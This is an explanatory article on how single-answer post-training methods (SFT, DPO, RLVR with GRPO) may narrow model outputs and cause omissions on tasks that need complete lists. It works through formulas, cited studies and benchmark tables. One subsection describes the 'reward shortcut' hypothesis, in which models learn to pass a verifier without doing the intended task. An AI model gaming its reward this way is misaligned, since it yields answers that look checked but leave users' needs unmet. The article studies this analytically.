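# Single-answer post-training and incomplete answers in frontier AI models

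## Single-answer training and tasks that need a complete set

Single-answer post-training tunes a language model, after pretraining and before release, on questions for which one answer counts as correct. It is a standard step in turning a model that only continues text into one that solves mathematics problems, writes programs and answers factual questions. Many tasks, however, have several correct answers and need all of them. For example, a doctor wants every diagnosis that fits the symptoms, and a programmer wants every fault in a file. Training that rewards one answer might teach a model to leave out the rest.

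### From base model to assistant

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. During pretraining, developers feed it trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code, and adjust its parameters so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. The result is a base model, which continues any text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since exam papers contain both. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pretraining.

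The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has published an unusually full record of the process, including the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The institute pretrained them on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then put the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, through three stages of post-training.

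In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which came first, the model sees a prompt $x$ with a reference answer $y$, and training raises the probability of each token of that answer by minimising $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. The formula has no term for any other answer. Because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, raising the probability of the reference answer lowers the total probability of the others. A dataset can reduce this effect by repeating a prompt with different reference answers. The 2.27 million SFT examples for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think include up to 16 completions per prompt for much of the mathematics and code, though for a mathematics problem these should be different routes to the same result.

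Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of them marked better. Training raises the better answer $y_c$ relative to the worse one $y_r$ by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. Ettinger and colleagues took the better answers from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the worse ones from a very small one, Qwen 3 0.6B. The contrast did the work: more SFT on the better answers alone cut an early checkpoint's average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Nothing in DPO favours short or partial answers as such. If the better answer in a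 pair is a full list and the worse one a partial list, DPO rewards completeness.

The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), drops the reference text. The model writes its own answers, and an automatic check, the verifier, decides which of them earn a reward. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[R(y,y^*)],$$

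where $y^*$ is the one answer that dataset $D$ records for prompt $x$, and $R$ is 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to it and 0 if not. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, credit the DeepSeek-R1 model with making the method popular and say that most open reasoning models now rest on it.

DeepSeek-R1 paired these rewards with an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt the model samples a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer gets an advantage, its score relative to the group:

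$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable, usually with a cap on the size of each step. Suppose that two answers in a group of eight are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one of −0.58. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out, however many of the eight were wrong. Olmo 3 discards such groups, and it also leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard.

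What the model learns depends on the verifier. For mathematics, Olmo 3's verifier normalizes the final answer and compares it with a single reference answer. For code, it runs test cases and accepts any program that passes them. For instructions with checkable constraints, a response earns the reward only if it meets all of them. For some chat prompts, a second language model grades the response against a reference.

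### When one answer is recorded

Single-answer data are training questions with one answer recorded or accepted as correct, whether or not others are valid. This definition covers three situations with very different risks.

Some questions have only one valid answer. A model that always gives 408 as the product of 17 and 24 has left nothing out. But verifiers often reject a right answer because it is in an unfamiliar form, such as "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct, and had been rejected mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation. *TinyV* (2025), which analyses such rejections in real training data, also names language differences as the main source. These verifiers failed to recognise the same answer written differently, so the 38.5% is not an estimate of how many questions have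 several answers.

Other questions have several valid answers, but the key records only one. The SimpleQuestions benchmark shows how much this can distort a score. Each of its questions is based on a single fact in Freebase, a large database of facts, and the key lists only the object of that fact. For a question such as "name a film directed by X", the key holds one film, although every film by that director is correct. Terrenzi and Ayvaz (2026), in *Delegate or Pay*, ran an AI agent with access to the database on 1,000 of these questions and scored it twice, once against the key and once against all the objects that Freebase gives for the same subject and relation. They grouped the questions by the size of the largest collection the agent retrieved, which is roughly the number of candidate answers.

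| Candidate answers (approximate) | Questions | Matches the label | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 710 | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| 6–100 | 134 | 64.2% | 81.3% |
| More than 100 | 156 | 9.0% | 80.8% |
| All | 1,000 | 73.9% | 87.6% |

The label score and the share of valid answers agree when there are few candidates, but with more than 100 candidates the label score drops sharply while the share of valid answers stays above 80%. The label score then mostly measures whether the agent guessed the annotator's pick. Of the 261 answers that missed the label, 168 were valid. The validity score considers only the first answer the agent returned, so it doesn't test whether the agent can produce a complete list. Terrenzi and Ayvaz also audited a test set rather than training data.

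The same key would do damage as a reward, though. Suppose a model trained with GRPO samples eight different films, all by the right director, but the key lists only one of them. If advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation, the listed film gets +0.875 and each of the other seven gets −0.125, so training would make seven correct answers less likely. It is hard to say how often this happens in actual training sets. Gupta and Joshi report one study that collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as false labels and found that 16.4% of them were correct, because either the key was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed. The figure does not separate the two causes.

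Finally, a question may call for any one of several answers, with a verifier that accepts them all. Programming exercises are the usual example, because many programs pass the same tests and the user needs only one that works. "Name a film directed by X" would also belong here if the answer key listed every film. The training signal is correct in these cases, but it never rewards the model for giving a second answer.

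### Tasks whose correct output is a set

The correct output of a set-valued task is a set of answers, such as all the allergens in a recipe, all the clauses of a contract that mention a deadline, or all the drugs on a patient's chart that interact with a new prescription. A response that correctly names only one allergen in a recipe is of little use to someone with two allergies.

What makes an answer valid depends on the task. Puri and colleagues give the example of a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen. A doctor may suspect appendicitis or a kidney stone, and may order a blood count and a urinalysis. Both tests are correct answers, but probably only one of the diagnoses is true. The doctor lists both diagnoses because they fit the symptoms and the evidence does not yet show which is right. A complete answer in medicine usually includes every possibility that fits what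 is known so far.

To score a list, let $S^*$ be the set of valid answers and $\hat S$ the set that the model wrote. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, use the standard definitions:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\hat S \cap S^*|}{|\hat S|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\hat S \cap S^*|}{|S^*|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,|\hat S \cap S^*|}{|\hat S| + |S^*|}.$$

Precision is the share of listed answers that are valid. Recall, or completeness, is the share of valid answers that are listed. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two and cannot exceed twice the smaller one, so a list with very low recall has a low F1 even if its precision is perfect.

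Suppose that the valid answers are a, b, c and d, and that three models respond as follows.

| Output | Precision | Recall | F1 | Contains a valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1/4 | 0.40 | yes |
| a, b and a wrong item x | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.57 | yes |
| a, b, c, d and six wrong items | 4/10 | 1 | 0.57 | yes |

A verifier that checks for only one valid answer passes all three, and it would give a perfect list the same reward. A set-level reward, which is computed on the whole list, could distinguish them, but F1 alone would still score the last two equally. The list with x has two omissions, which are valid answers missing from the output. The ten-item list is an example of over-listing, which means adding doubtful answers to raise recall, which lowers precision. Which is worse depends on the use. A doctor can rule out six unlikely diseases but cannot rule out one that nobody mentioned,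 whereas a programmer may stop reading a list of false alarms. Omissions are also harder to notice, as Chen and colleagues observe, because a reviewer can challenge a wrong item on the page but not one that is absent.

All these scores depend on the answer key being complete. If a model lists a valid answer that the key lacks, the answer counts as an error and the measured precision is too low.

### Three claims and their rivals

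The suspicion that single-answer training produces incomplete answers combines three claims. Each can be true or false regardless of the others, and each needs its own kind of test.

The narrowing claim is that after single-answer training, a model asked the same question many times gives fewer different answers than before, an effect known as diversity collapse. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For independent samples that each succeed with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. If a base model solves each of two problems 30% of the time, and a tuned model always solves one and never the other, the tuned model scores higher on single attempts, 50% to 30%. With ten attempts per problem, the base model reaches 97% and the tuned model stays at 50%.

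Researchers disagree about whether real models behave like this. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which base models narrow or erase the lead of RLVR-trained models when both get the same number of attempts. It also reviews studies in which longer training, or rewards that favour unlikely correct answers, led to solutions that sampling from the base model did not produce. Pass@k is also an imperfect measure of completeness. If a question has four valid answers and a model gives the same one a hundred times, its pass@100 is perfect, so evaluations also need to count the distinct valid answers.

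The omission claim is that single-answer training lowers recall within a single response, even when the prompt plainly asks for a full list. This does not follow from narrowing. A model that always gives "a" when asked for an answer may still write a, b, c and d when asked for all of them, because the request changes the probabilities. Omission could also occur without narrowing, if a model's lists vary from one attempt to the next but are each too short.

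The shortcut claim is the broadest, and holds that the training teaches models to pass the verifier instead of doing the task. Researchers use the term "reward shortcut" for an output that passes the verifier without doing what the task intended. Under this claim, models could list too few answers or too many. If one valid answer is enough and the model is sure of one, the easiest way to pass is to stop there. If the model is unsure and the verifier accepts any list that contains a valid answer, it is safer to list more. A finding that models list too many answers could therefore support the shortcut claim and count against the omission claim.

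Incomplete answers also have explanations other than single-answer training. The simplest is that the model fails to retrieve the missing facts. It may never have learned them in pretraining, or may have learned them too weakly for the prompt to bring them up. If so, the base model should miss them as well, and no change to the post-training reward would help much.

Another possibility is that writing a list is hard in itself. Chen and colleagues break the probability of a list $e_1,\dots,e_k$ into its parts:

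$$p(\hat S) = p(\text{stop} \mid e_{1:k})\,\prod_{i=1}^{k} p(e_i \mid e_{<i}).$$

A model that can correctly judge whether any given candidate belongs on a list could still produce a poor list. To write one, it must find the candidates itself, keep track of those it has already written, and decide when there are no more, all without seeing the ones it left out. Single-answer training might make it harder for the model to stop at the right point, since it seldom rewards continuing after the first answer, but the difficulty would exist without it.

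Limits on output length can also cut a list short. Puri and colleagues, for example, capped each response at 1,536 tokens, including reasoning. Training for brevity can have the same effect. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 Instruct, the chat version of their model, to give shorter and more direct responses, and chose its DPO data partly for that purpose. If Olmo 3 Instruct left out more answers than the base model, the training for brevity would be as plausible a cause as the single-answer rewards.

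### Where causal evidence can come from

The direct way to test these claims on the strongest models would be to examine their training data, but outsiders mostly cannot. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, with training data among the most opaque topics. California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, such as Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that these mandates leave critical parts of the process undisclosed. The detail missing for testing these claims is how many post-training questions accept only one answer, and how many of those have more than one correct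 answer.

Even downloadable models can lack full training details. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. A few model families disclose more. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes models, uses OLMo and Apertus because their training data are known and their developers released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each stage. The two families order their stages differently, which helps to separate the effects of each stage. OLMo 2 went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before DPO. One line of OLMo 3 applies reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT.

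With such checkpoints, a researcher can ask the same question before and after a training stage and see when the model starts leaving out answers. But a stage changes several things at once, including the length and format of responses, so the cleanest evidence comes from training two copies of one model that differ only in their rewards. Both kinds of study rely mostly on open models, and the OLMo and Apertus checkpoints in that study have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Applying the results to frontier systems assumes that a much larger model, trained on undisclosed data, responds to the same incentives in the same way.

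## What single-answer objectives reward in theory

The formulas for SFT and RLVR show much of what these methods do when a question has several correct answers. Suppose films A, B and C are correct answers to "name a film directed by X", and a base model gives A 50% of the time, B 30%, C 10% and a wrong film, W, the remaining 10%.

### Copying the recorded answers

SFT minimises the average negative log-probability of the reference answers, a loss known as cross-entropy. Let $q(y)$ be the share of a question's reference answers that are $y$, and $\pi(y)$ the probability that the model gives $y$. The loss on that question has two parts:

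$$-\sum_y q(y)\log \pi(y) \;=\; -\sum_y q(y)\log q(y) \;+\; \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

The first part is the entropy of the reference answers, which measures how varied they are and which training cannot change. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$, which measures how far the model is from the references and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $q$. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each answer as often as it appears in the references. If half of the annotators wrote A, 30% wrote B and 20% wrote C, the best-fitting model gives the three films in those proportions. If the data contain only C, it always gives C.

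A language model turns scores called logits, $z_y$, into probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi(y) = e^{z_y}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. If each whole answer has its own logit, a gradient step changes that logit in proportion to $q(y) - \pi(y)$. With only C recorded, the steps are +0.9 for C, −0.5 for A, −0.3 for B and −0.1 for W. Training lowers the logits of the two unrecorded correct films more than that of the wrong one because they started out more probable.

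Real training is less extreme, because a model sees most questions only a few times and uses the same parameters for all of them. Its answer to a new question depends on the pattern across the dataset. If annotators always name the director's best-known film, the model learns to do the same. If they pick a film at random, the model learns to vary its answers under the same loss, even though each question has only one recorded answer. Single-answer data therefore narrow a model's answers more when the annotators' choices are more predictable.

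Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, describe SFT as cloning the demonstrator's distribution, and argue that this is the wrong aim when any correct answer will do. If each question has three correct answers, a demonstrator who is always correct may use any of seven non-empty subsets of them. Over ten questions that makes 282 million possible combinations, even though the rule for what is correct may be simple. They prove that maximum likelihood, the principle behind SFT, can fail to generalise in such cases, and propose a learning method based on the possible rules for correctness instead. But their method also aims to produce one good answer per question, and they state that the learner need not reproduce all the correct ones.

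*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single recorded answer also carries less information than the full set. The paper compares learners that see every correct answer, learners that see one, and learners that propose an answer and are told whether it is correct, much as a verifier would do. In one example, the possible answers are 1, 2 and 3, and one of two rules holds. Under the "always 1" rule, 1 is correct for every question, along with either 2 or 3, depending on the question. Under the "never 1" rule, 2 and 3 are correct for every question and 1 is always wrong. Seeing one full answer set is enough to tell which rule holds, and so is proposing 1 once. After that, the learner can answer every question correctly.

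However, an annotator who never writes 1 could produce the same data under both rules. A learner that then answers 1 to new questions is always wrong under the "never 1" rule, while one that avoids 1 has to guess between 2 and 3 under the "always 1" rule. Even where learning from single answers is possible, it can take a lot of data. For questions with up to three correct answers, halving the error rate takes roughly twice as many full sets of correct answers but, in the worst case, about eight times as many single answers. These results concern accuracy, since the learner in this theory outputs only one answer per question.

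*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of post-training, points out that training a model to imitate someone's examples can bring it up to that person's level but no higher. This suggests that if annotators list only three of five valid answers, the model will learn to list three.

### Habits tied to the form of a question

The SFT loss does not distinguish features of a question that should determine the answer from features that merely appear alongside the answer in the training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) shows that models learn both. The paper studies Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data. About 250 of the model's SFT examples correct a false claim about an invention, such as the premise of a user's question about when James Watt invented the airplane. After training, the model also denied true claims in the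 same format, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

To establish the cause, they trained models on different numbers of these examples. Removing the corrections reduced the false denials, and so did adding questions about true inventions with proper answers. All the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

Murray and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears more directly on incomplete answers. Tülu 3's training data include extraction tasks with a distinctive layout, including headings such as "Context:", that ask for short replies such as "YES" or "No". The researchers put 1,500 logical reasoning questions into this layout without asking for a short reply. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average and were often a single word, and its performance fell by 14%. Qwen2 7B, which was trained on different data, hardly changed.

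Later training doesn't necessarily remove such habits. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, many questions contained LaTeX, a markup language for formulas, and 65% of the answers used a Python algebra package. Adding LaTeX to other mathematics problems raised the model's use of the package by 50%, although the model could not run the code and often invented the output. The habit persisted through the RLVR stage.

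Murray and colleagues also found odd responses in commercial models from late 2025. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct sum. Those models' training data are not public, and even for Tülu 3 the analysis traces behaviour only to SFT examples. Still, the extraction experiment suggests one way single-answer data could cause omissions. If questions of a certain form nearly always have one short answer in the data, a model may answer any question of that form briefly, even when the user needs a full list. Murray and colleagues did not test this.

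### The same reward for every split

RLVR has no reference text to copy. With a verifier that gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one, the expected reward on a question is the total probability of the correct answers:

$$J = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi(y).$$

In the film example, $J$ is 0.9. A model that gives A, B and C 30% of the time each also scores 0.9. A model that always gives A scores 1, as does one that gives each correct film a third of the time. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) starts its explanation of diversity collapse from these equal scores. The objective does not favour narrow models, so any narrowing must come from how training moves through the equally good solutions.

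For a softmax, the gradient of $J$ is simple. Changing the logit $z_y$ changes $\pi(k)$ at the rate $\pi(k)(1-\pi(k))$ if $k=y$, and at the rate $-\pi(k)\pi(y)$ otherwise. Adding up these changes over the correct answers gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_y} = \pi(y)\,(r_y - J),$$

where $r_y$ is the reward for answer $y$. In the example the steps are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for A, 0.03 for B, 0.01 for C and 0.1 × (−0.9) = −0.09 for W. All three correct films have the same reward, but A's logit rises five times as fast as C's. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the probabilities are 51.2% for A, 30.1% for B, 9.8% for C and 8.9% for W. Accuracy has improved, yet C has become less likely, although it is a correct answer and its logit went up. The softmax depends on relative scores, and C's score rose by less than the average.

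*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyses the same kind of softmax training and finds that the quantities $e^{-z_y}$ change at the same rate for all answers with equal rewards, so the differences between them stay constant. In the film example, these constant differences imply that when accuracy reaches 99%, the model gives A 69% of the time, B 24% and C 6%. With unlimited training, A's share approaches 100%.

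The late stages are slow because the steps for correct answers contain the factor $1-J$, which shrinks as accuracy rises. GRPO partly offsets this by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. In large groups, that multiplies each step by $1/\sqrt{J(1-J)}$, which is 3.3 at 90% accuracy and 10 at 99%. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which models GRPO with an unreliable verifier, also derives a steady concentration among the correct answers.

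The concentration depends on the update rule. Natural gradient ascent measures the size of a step by the change in the probabilities instead of the logits. Each probability then follows the replicator equation, growing at the rate $\pi(y)(r_y-J)$, so the probabilities of A, B and C all grow by the same percentage and keep their ratio of 5 to 3 to 1. A real language model matches neither case exactly, because it has no separate logit for each answer, and an update that raises the probability of one answer may raise or lower the probabilities of others.

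### How sampling turns a lead into a collapse

GRPO estimates the gradient from a small group of sampled answers and reinforces the correct ones, so a correct answer that appears three times in a group gets three times the push of one that appears once. In groups of eight, film C, which has a probability of 10%, is absent 43% of the time. If its probability falls to 1%, it is absent 92% of the time. When it is absent, its logit gets no push, while the logits of the other correct films rise. Lochab and colleagues argue that the loss of an answer becomes practically irreversible once its probability is far below one divided by the group size.

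They checked this cycle in a toy experiment with 20 possible outputs, 3 of them correct. Each output had its own logit, so they could read off the exact probabilities at any time. They trained with GRPO for 300 steps from three starting points, with five random seeds for each.

| Starting ratio of the correct outputs | Which output came to dominate | Final entropy among correct outputs, as a share of the maximum |
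|---|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | The initial leader in all five runs | About 16% |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | The initial leader in all five runs | 32% |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | One output in three runs, each of the others in one | Not given |

A split of 96%, 3% and 1% would give an entropy of roughly 16%. The total probability of the correct outputs stayed high throughout, so a plot of accuracy would not have shown the change. The runs with equal starting probabilities are the most informative, because equally probable answers get equal steps under the exact gradient and would have stayed equal. Chance differences between samples must have broken the tie, and training then amplified them.

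The experiment confirms that the mechanism works, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is in a language model, where answers share parameters. Lochab and colleagues apply their analysis to mathematics problems, where they treat all solutions that use the same reasoning strategy as one "answer". A model that keeps only one strategy for reaching the number 408 has become less varied, but it has not omitted a valid result. The analysis is therefore relevant to completeness only when the correct outputs differ in substance, as the films do.

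### A penalty for leaving the base model

Many training recipes include a safeguard against drifting too far. They subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the KL divergence between the trained model and the base model. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out what this does when rewards are 0 or 1. If $\pi_0$ is the base model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the objective is

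$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_y] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

and the best possible distribution is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r_y/\beta}$. Every correct answer gets the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, so the correct answers keep the proportions they had in the base model. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the wrong answers disappear and the result is the base model conditioned on being correct, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. It is the distribution closest to the base model among all those that never give a wrong answer.

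For the film example, the results of the different training rules are far apart.

| Training rule | A | B | C | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| SFT with only C recorded, perfect fit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Exact softmax gradient on the reward, at 99% accuracy | 69% | 24% | 6% | 1% |
| Exact softmax gradient on the reward, unlimited training | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
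| Reward with a vanishing KL penalty, best solution | 56% | 33% | 11% | 0% |

The filtered model preserves the base model's variety, which would be some reassurance to anyone worried about lost answers. But it adds no variety, so a valid answer that the base model gives once in ten thousand attempts stays about that rare, unless the base model is usually wrong.

In practice, trained models do lose variety, and the simplest explanation is that some developers drop the penalty. Dymetman cites researchers who argue that it holds back long chains of reasoning, and Lochab and colleagues set it to zero in their training runs. Without the penalty, the objective no longer favors the filtered model, and the split between answers depends on the dynamics of training.

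Even with a penalty, the network may not be able to represent the filtered model. Always producing one fixed correct output is easy, since the network only has to favour one token at each position. To keep many correct outputs in the right proportions and exclude all the wrong ones, it has to coordinate its token probabilities at every point where the outputs branch. If it can't do this and $\beta$ is small, then in the objective a slight gain in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety.

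Dymetman illustrates this with five possible outputs, three of them correct, and two candidate models. The first model is correct 93% of the time and keeps the correct outputs in the base model's proportions. The second is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. The second model scores higher on the objective when $\beta$ is below about 0.064.

He also trained a very small model to see the effect. It wrote sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the verifier accepted the 9 of 27 sequences whose last token matched the first. The model chose each token based only on the one before it, so the first token could not directly influence the last. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and with $\beta$ at 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. The filtered model puts about 49%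 of its probability on the six valid sequences that use two different tokens.

The same small model stayed closer to the filtered model and kept much more variety when Dymetman fitted it with the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which penalises a model for missing valid outputs. But only about 39% of its outputs were valid, barely more than the base model's 35%. When a model cannot represent the filtered distribution, variety and accuracy can conflict, and changing the objective only changes which one is reduced.

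Training can also get stuck before it reaches the filtered distribution. Dymetman repeated the experiment with a model that could represent this distribution exactly. When he started from the base model with a very small $\beta$, the model still collapsed, because the early steps towards accuracy moved it to a single output before the penalty could restore the others. Starting from a solution found with a larger $\beta$ made the collapse much milder. He presents collapse as a qualitative prediction for real language models but does not prove that it must occur.

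### How many distinct answers repeated sampling finds

Once a model's probability is concentrated on a few answers, asking it repeatedly is a poor way to collect the rest. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on which several hypotheses fit the same observations, quantifies this. Suppose a model always gives valid hypotheses and draws each attempt independently, with probability $p(h)$ for hypothesis $h$. The chance that $h$ appears at least once in $N$ attempts is $1-(1-p(h))^N$, and summing this over all hypotheses gives the expected number of distinct hypotheses found.

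Now let $K$ favourite hypotheses hold a share $\alpha$ of the probability. Each favourite adds at most 1 to the expected number. Each of the others adds at most $N p(h)$, because the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts cannot exceed $N$ times the chance in one. Together the others hold $1-\alpha$ of the probability, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{distinct hypotheses}] \le K + N(1-\alpha).$$

If a question has 100 valid hypotheses and a model puts 99% of its probability on 5 of them and the remaining 1% on the other 95, 100 attempts will yield at most 5 + 100 × 0.01 = 6 distinct hypotheses on average. Recall therefore averages at most 6%, even though every attempt is correct. A model that gave all 100 hypotheses equal probability would find about 63 in the same number of attempts. More sampling helps the first model only slowly. If the 1% is spread evenly over the 95 hypotheses, the model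 needs about 6,600 attempts to find half of those 95 on average.

The bound holds for any generator with a peaked distribution, whatever made it peaked. Chen, Lin and colleagues stress that the problem is not specific to language models, though they report that the frontier models they tested behave this way. They also say the way to avoid it is to steer each attempt away from hypotheses already found. A model that can see its earlier answers may do this, in which case its attempts are no longer independent and the bound does not apply.

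### From single answers to requested lists

The results so far concern repeated single answers, so they do not carry over directly to omissions from lists. A model writing a list conditions each answer on the earlier ones, and a request for all of X's films is a different prompt from a request for one.

The RLVR formula can cover lists if each list counts as one output. Suppose that, when asked for one film, a model writes "A" 60% of the time, "A and B" 30% and "W" 10%. A strict verifier that accepts only a single valid film gives an expected reward of 0.6. The logit steps are then +0.24 for "A", −0.18 for "A and B" and −0.06 for "W", so the model is trained not to write lists. A lenient verifier that accepts any output with a valid film gives an expected reward of 0.9 and steps of +0.06, +0.03 and −0.09. The logit for "A" still rises more than the logit for "A and B", but only because "A"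 was more common at the start. If "A and B" had been more common, its logit would have risen more.

Explaining omissions in requested lists this way requires two further assumptions. First, the training must penalise lists or start from a model that rarely writes them. Second, the resulting habit must spread from questions that ask for one answer to requests that ask for all. The second assumption is an inference that neither Dymetman nor Lochab and colleagues test. It is plausible because Murray and colleagues show that a prompt's surface form can trigger habits where they are inappropriate. But the words "list all" are a clear signal, and a model whose training data include good lists could learn to distinguish the two kinds of request. A direct test would train one copy of a model with the strict verifier and another with the lenient one, then ask both for complete lists.

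## How complete current models' answers are on benchmarks

Models released in 2025 and 2026 often leave out valid answers, even when the task plainly requires all of them. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, and the reliability of the scores depends on how thoroughly they searched for valid answers to include in the answer key.

### Lists collected from the web

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, contains 900 research tasks that require AI systems to search the web. One task is to list every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. Other tasks have a single answer or combine several sub-questions. The prompts specify a date or a fixed source so that the correct answers stay the same.

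The person who wrote each prompt also wrote its answer. Three reviewers then researched the question without seeing that answer, and the team settled any disagreement or dropped the prompt as ambiguous. The answer key is therefore less likely to have gaps, though the writer and reviewers could all miss the same obscure item.

Gemini 2.5 Flash judges which of the listed items match the answer key. Gupta and colleagues report the average F1 and also sort responses into four groups. They give the shares of three groups, and the remaining responses are lists that contain some valid answers but not all.

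| System | Exactly right | Some valid answers missing | Complete, with wrong items added | Nothing right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 12.6% | 8.1% | 14.1% | 79.0 |
| GPT-5 | 59.4% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 19.9% | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6% | 20.8% | 9.9% | 12.8% | 76.9 |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 23.9% | 11.7% | 20.1% | 66.5 |

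The leading systems fall short of a perfect score in two opposite ways. Sometimes they stop too early, finding most of the items but missing the obscure ones. Other times they over-list, including wrong items along with the right ones. Asked which US states border Maine, for example, a system may add Vermont to the correct answer, New Hampshire. For the Gemini agent, partial lists are only slightly more common than complete lists with wrong additions. A learned habit of giving too few answers could explain the partial lists, but not the additions.

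A model can return a partial list for reasons other than a habit of stopping early. One prompt asked for US airports whose punctuality ranking had improved. GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that seemed to contain all the data, reported that it could not open Excel files, and gave up. The Gemini agent found the same data, kept looking elsewhere, and got part of the answer. The benchmark scores only the final list, so its scores may not distinguish a model that lacked a tool from one that stopped too early.

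Sampling eight answers per prompt instead of one raised the share of exactly right answers from 67.2% to 85.7%, which suggests that the agent could have found many of the missing items. All the systems in the table date from 2025, so the figures probably understate what agents can do at the end of 2026.

### Lists recalled from memory

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tests 34 models without web access on 9,045 questions, so the answers depend on what each model learned in training. The simpler questions ask only for names, such as the films that won a certain award between 2017 and 2022. The complex ones also ask for details, such as who received each nomination and whether they won. The average answer has 4.7 items.

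Annotators at Amazon built each answer from one Wikipedia table, and a second person checked the answer against the same table. The checkers flagged missing items in 532 of about 10,000 drafts, so people leave items out of lists too. After corrections, an audit of 481 questions found errors in 1.7%. But nobody checked the lists against other sources, so a model loses points if it names a valid item missing from the table.

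To score a response, a program pairs each listed item with the closest item in the answer key, and a language model judges whether the two match. On the complex questions, an item counts only if its details are also correct. The resulting F1 scores have a correlation of 0.965 with human grading.

When models answered directly, without extended reasoning first, GPT-5.4 had the best score, 36.5. The table shows how reasoning and access to the source page changed some models' scores.

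| Model | Memory only | Memory, with reasoning | Source page supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.5 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6 | 37.9 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0 | 36.2 | 75.8 |
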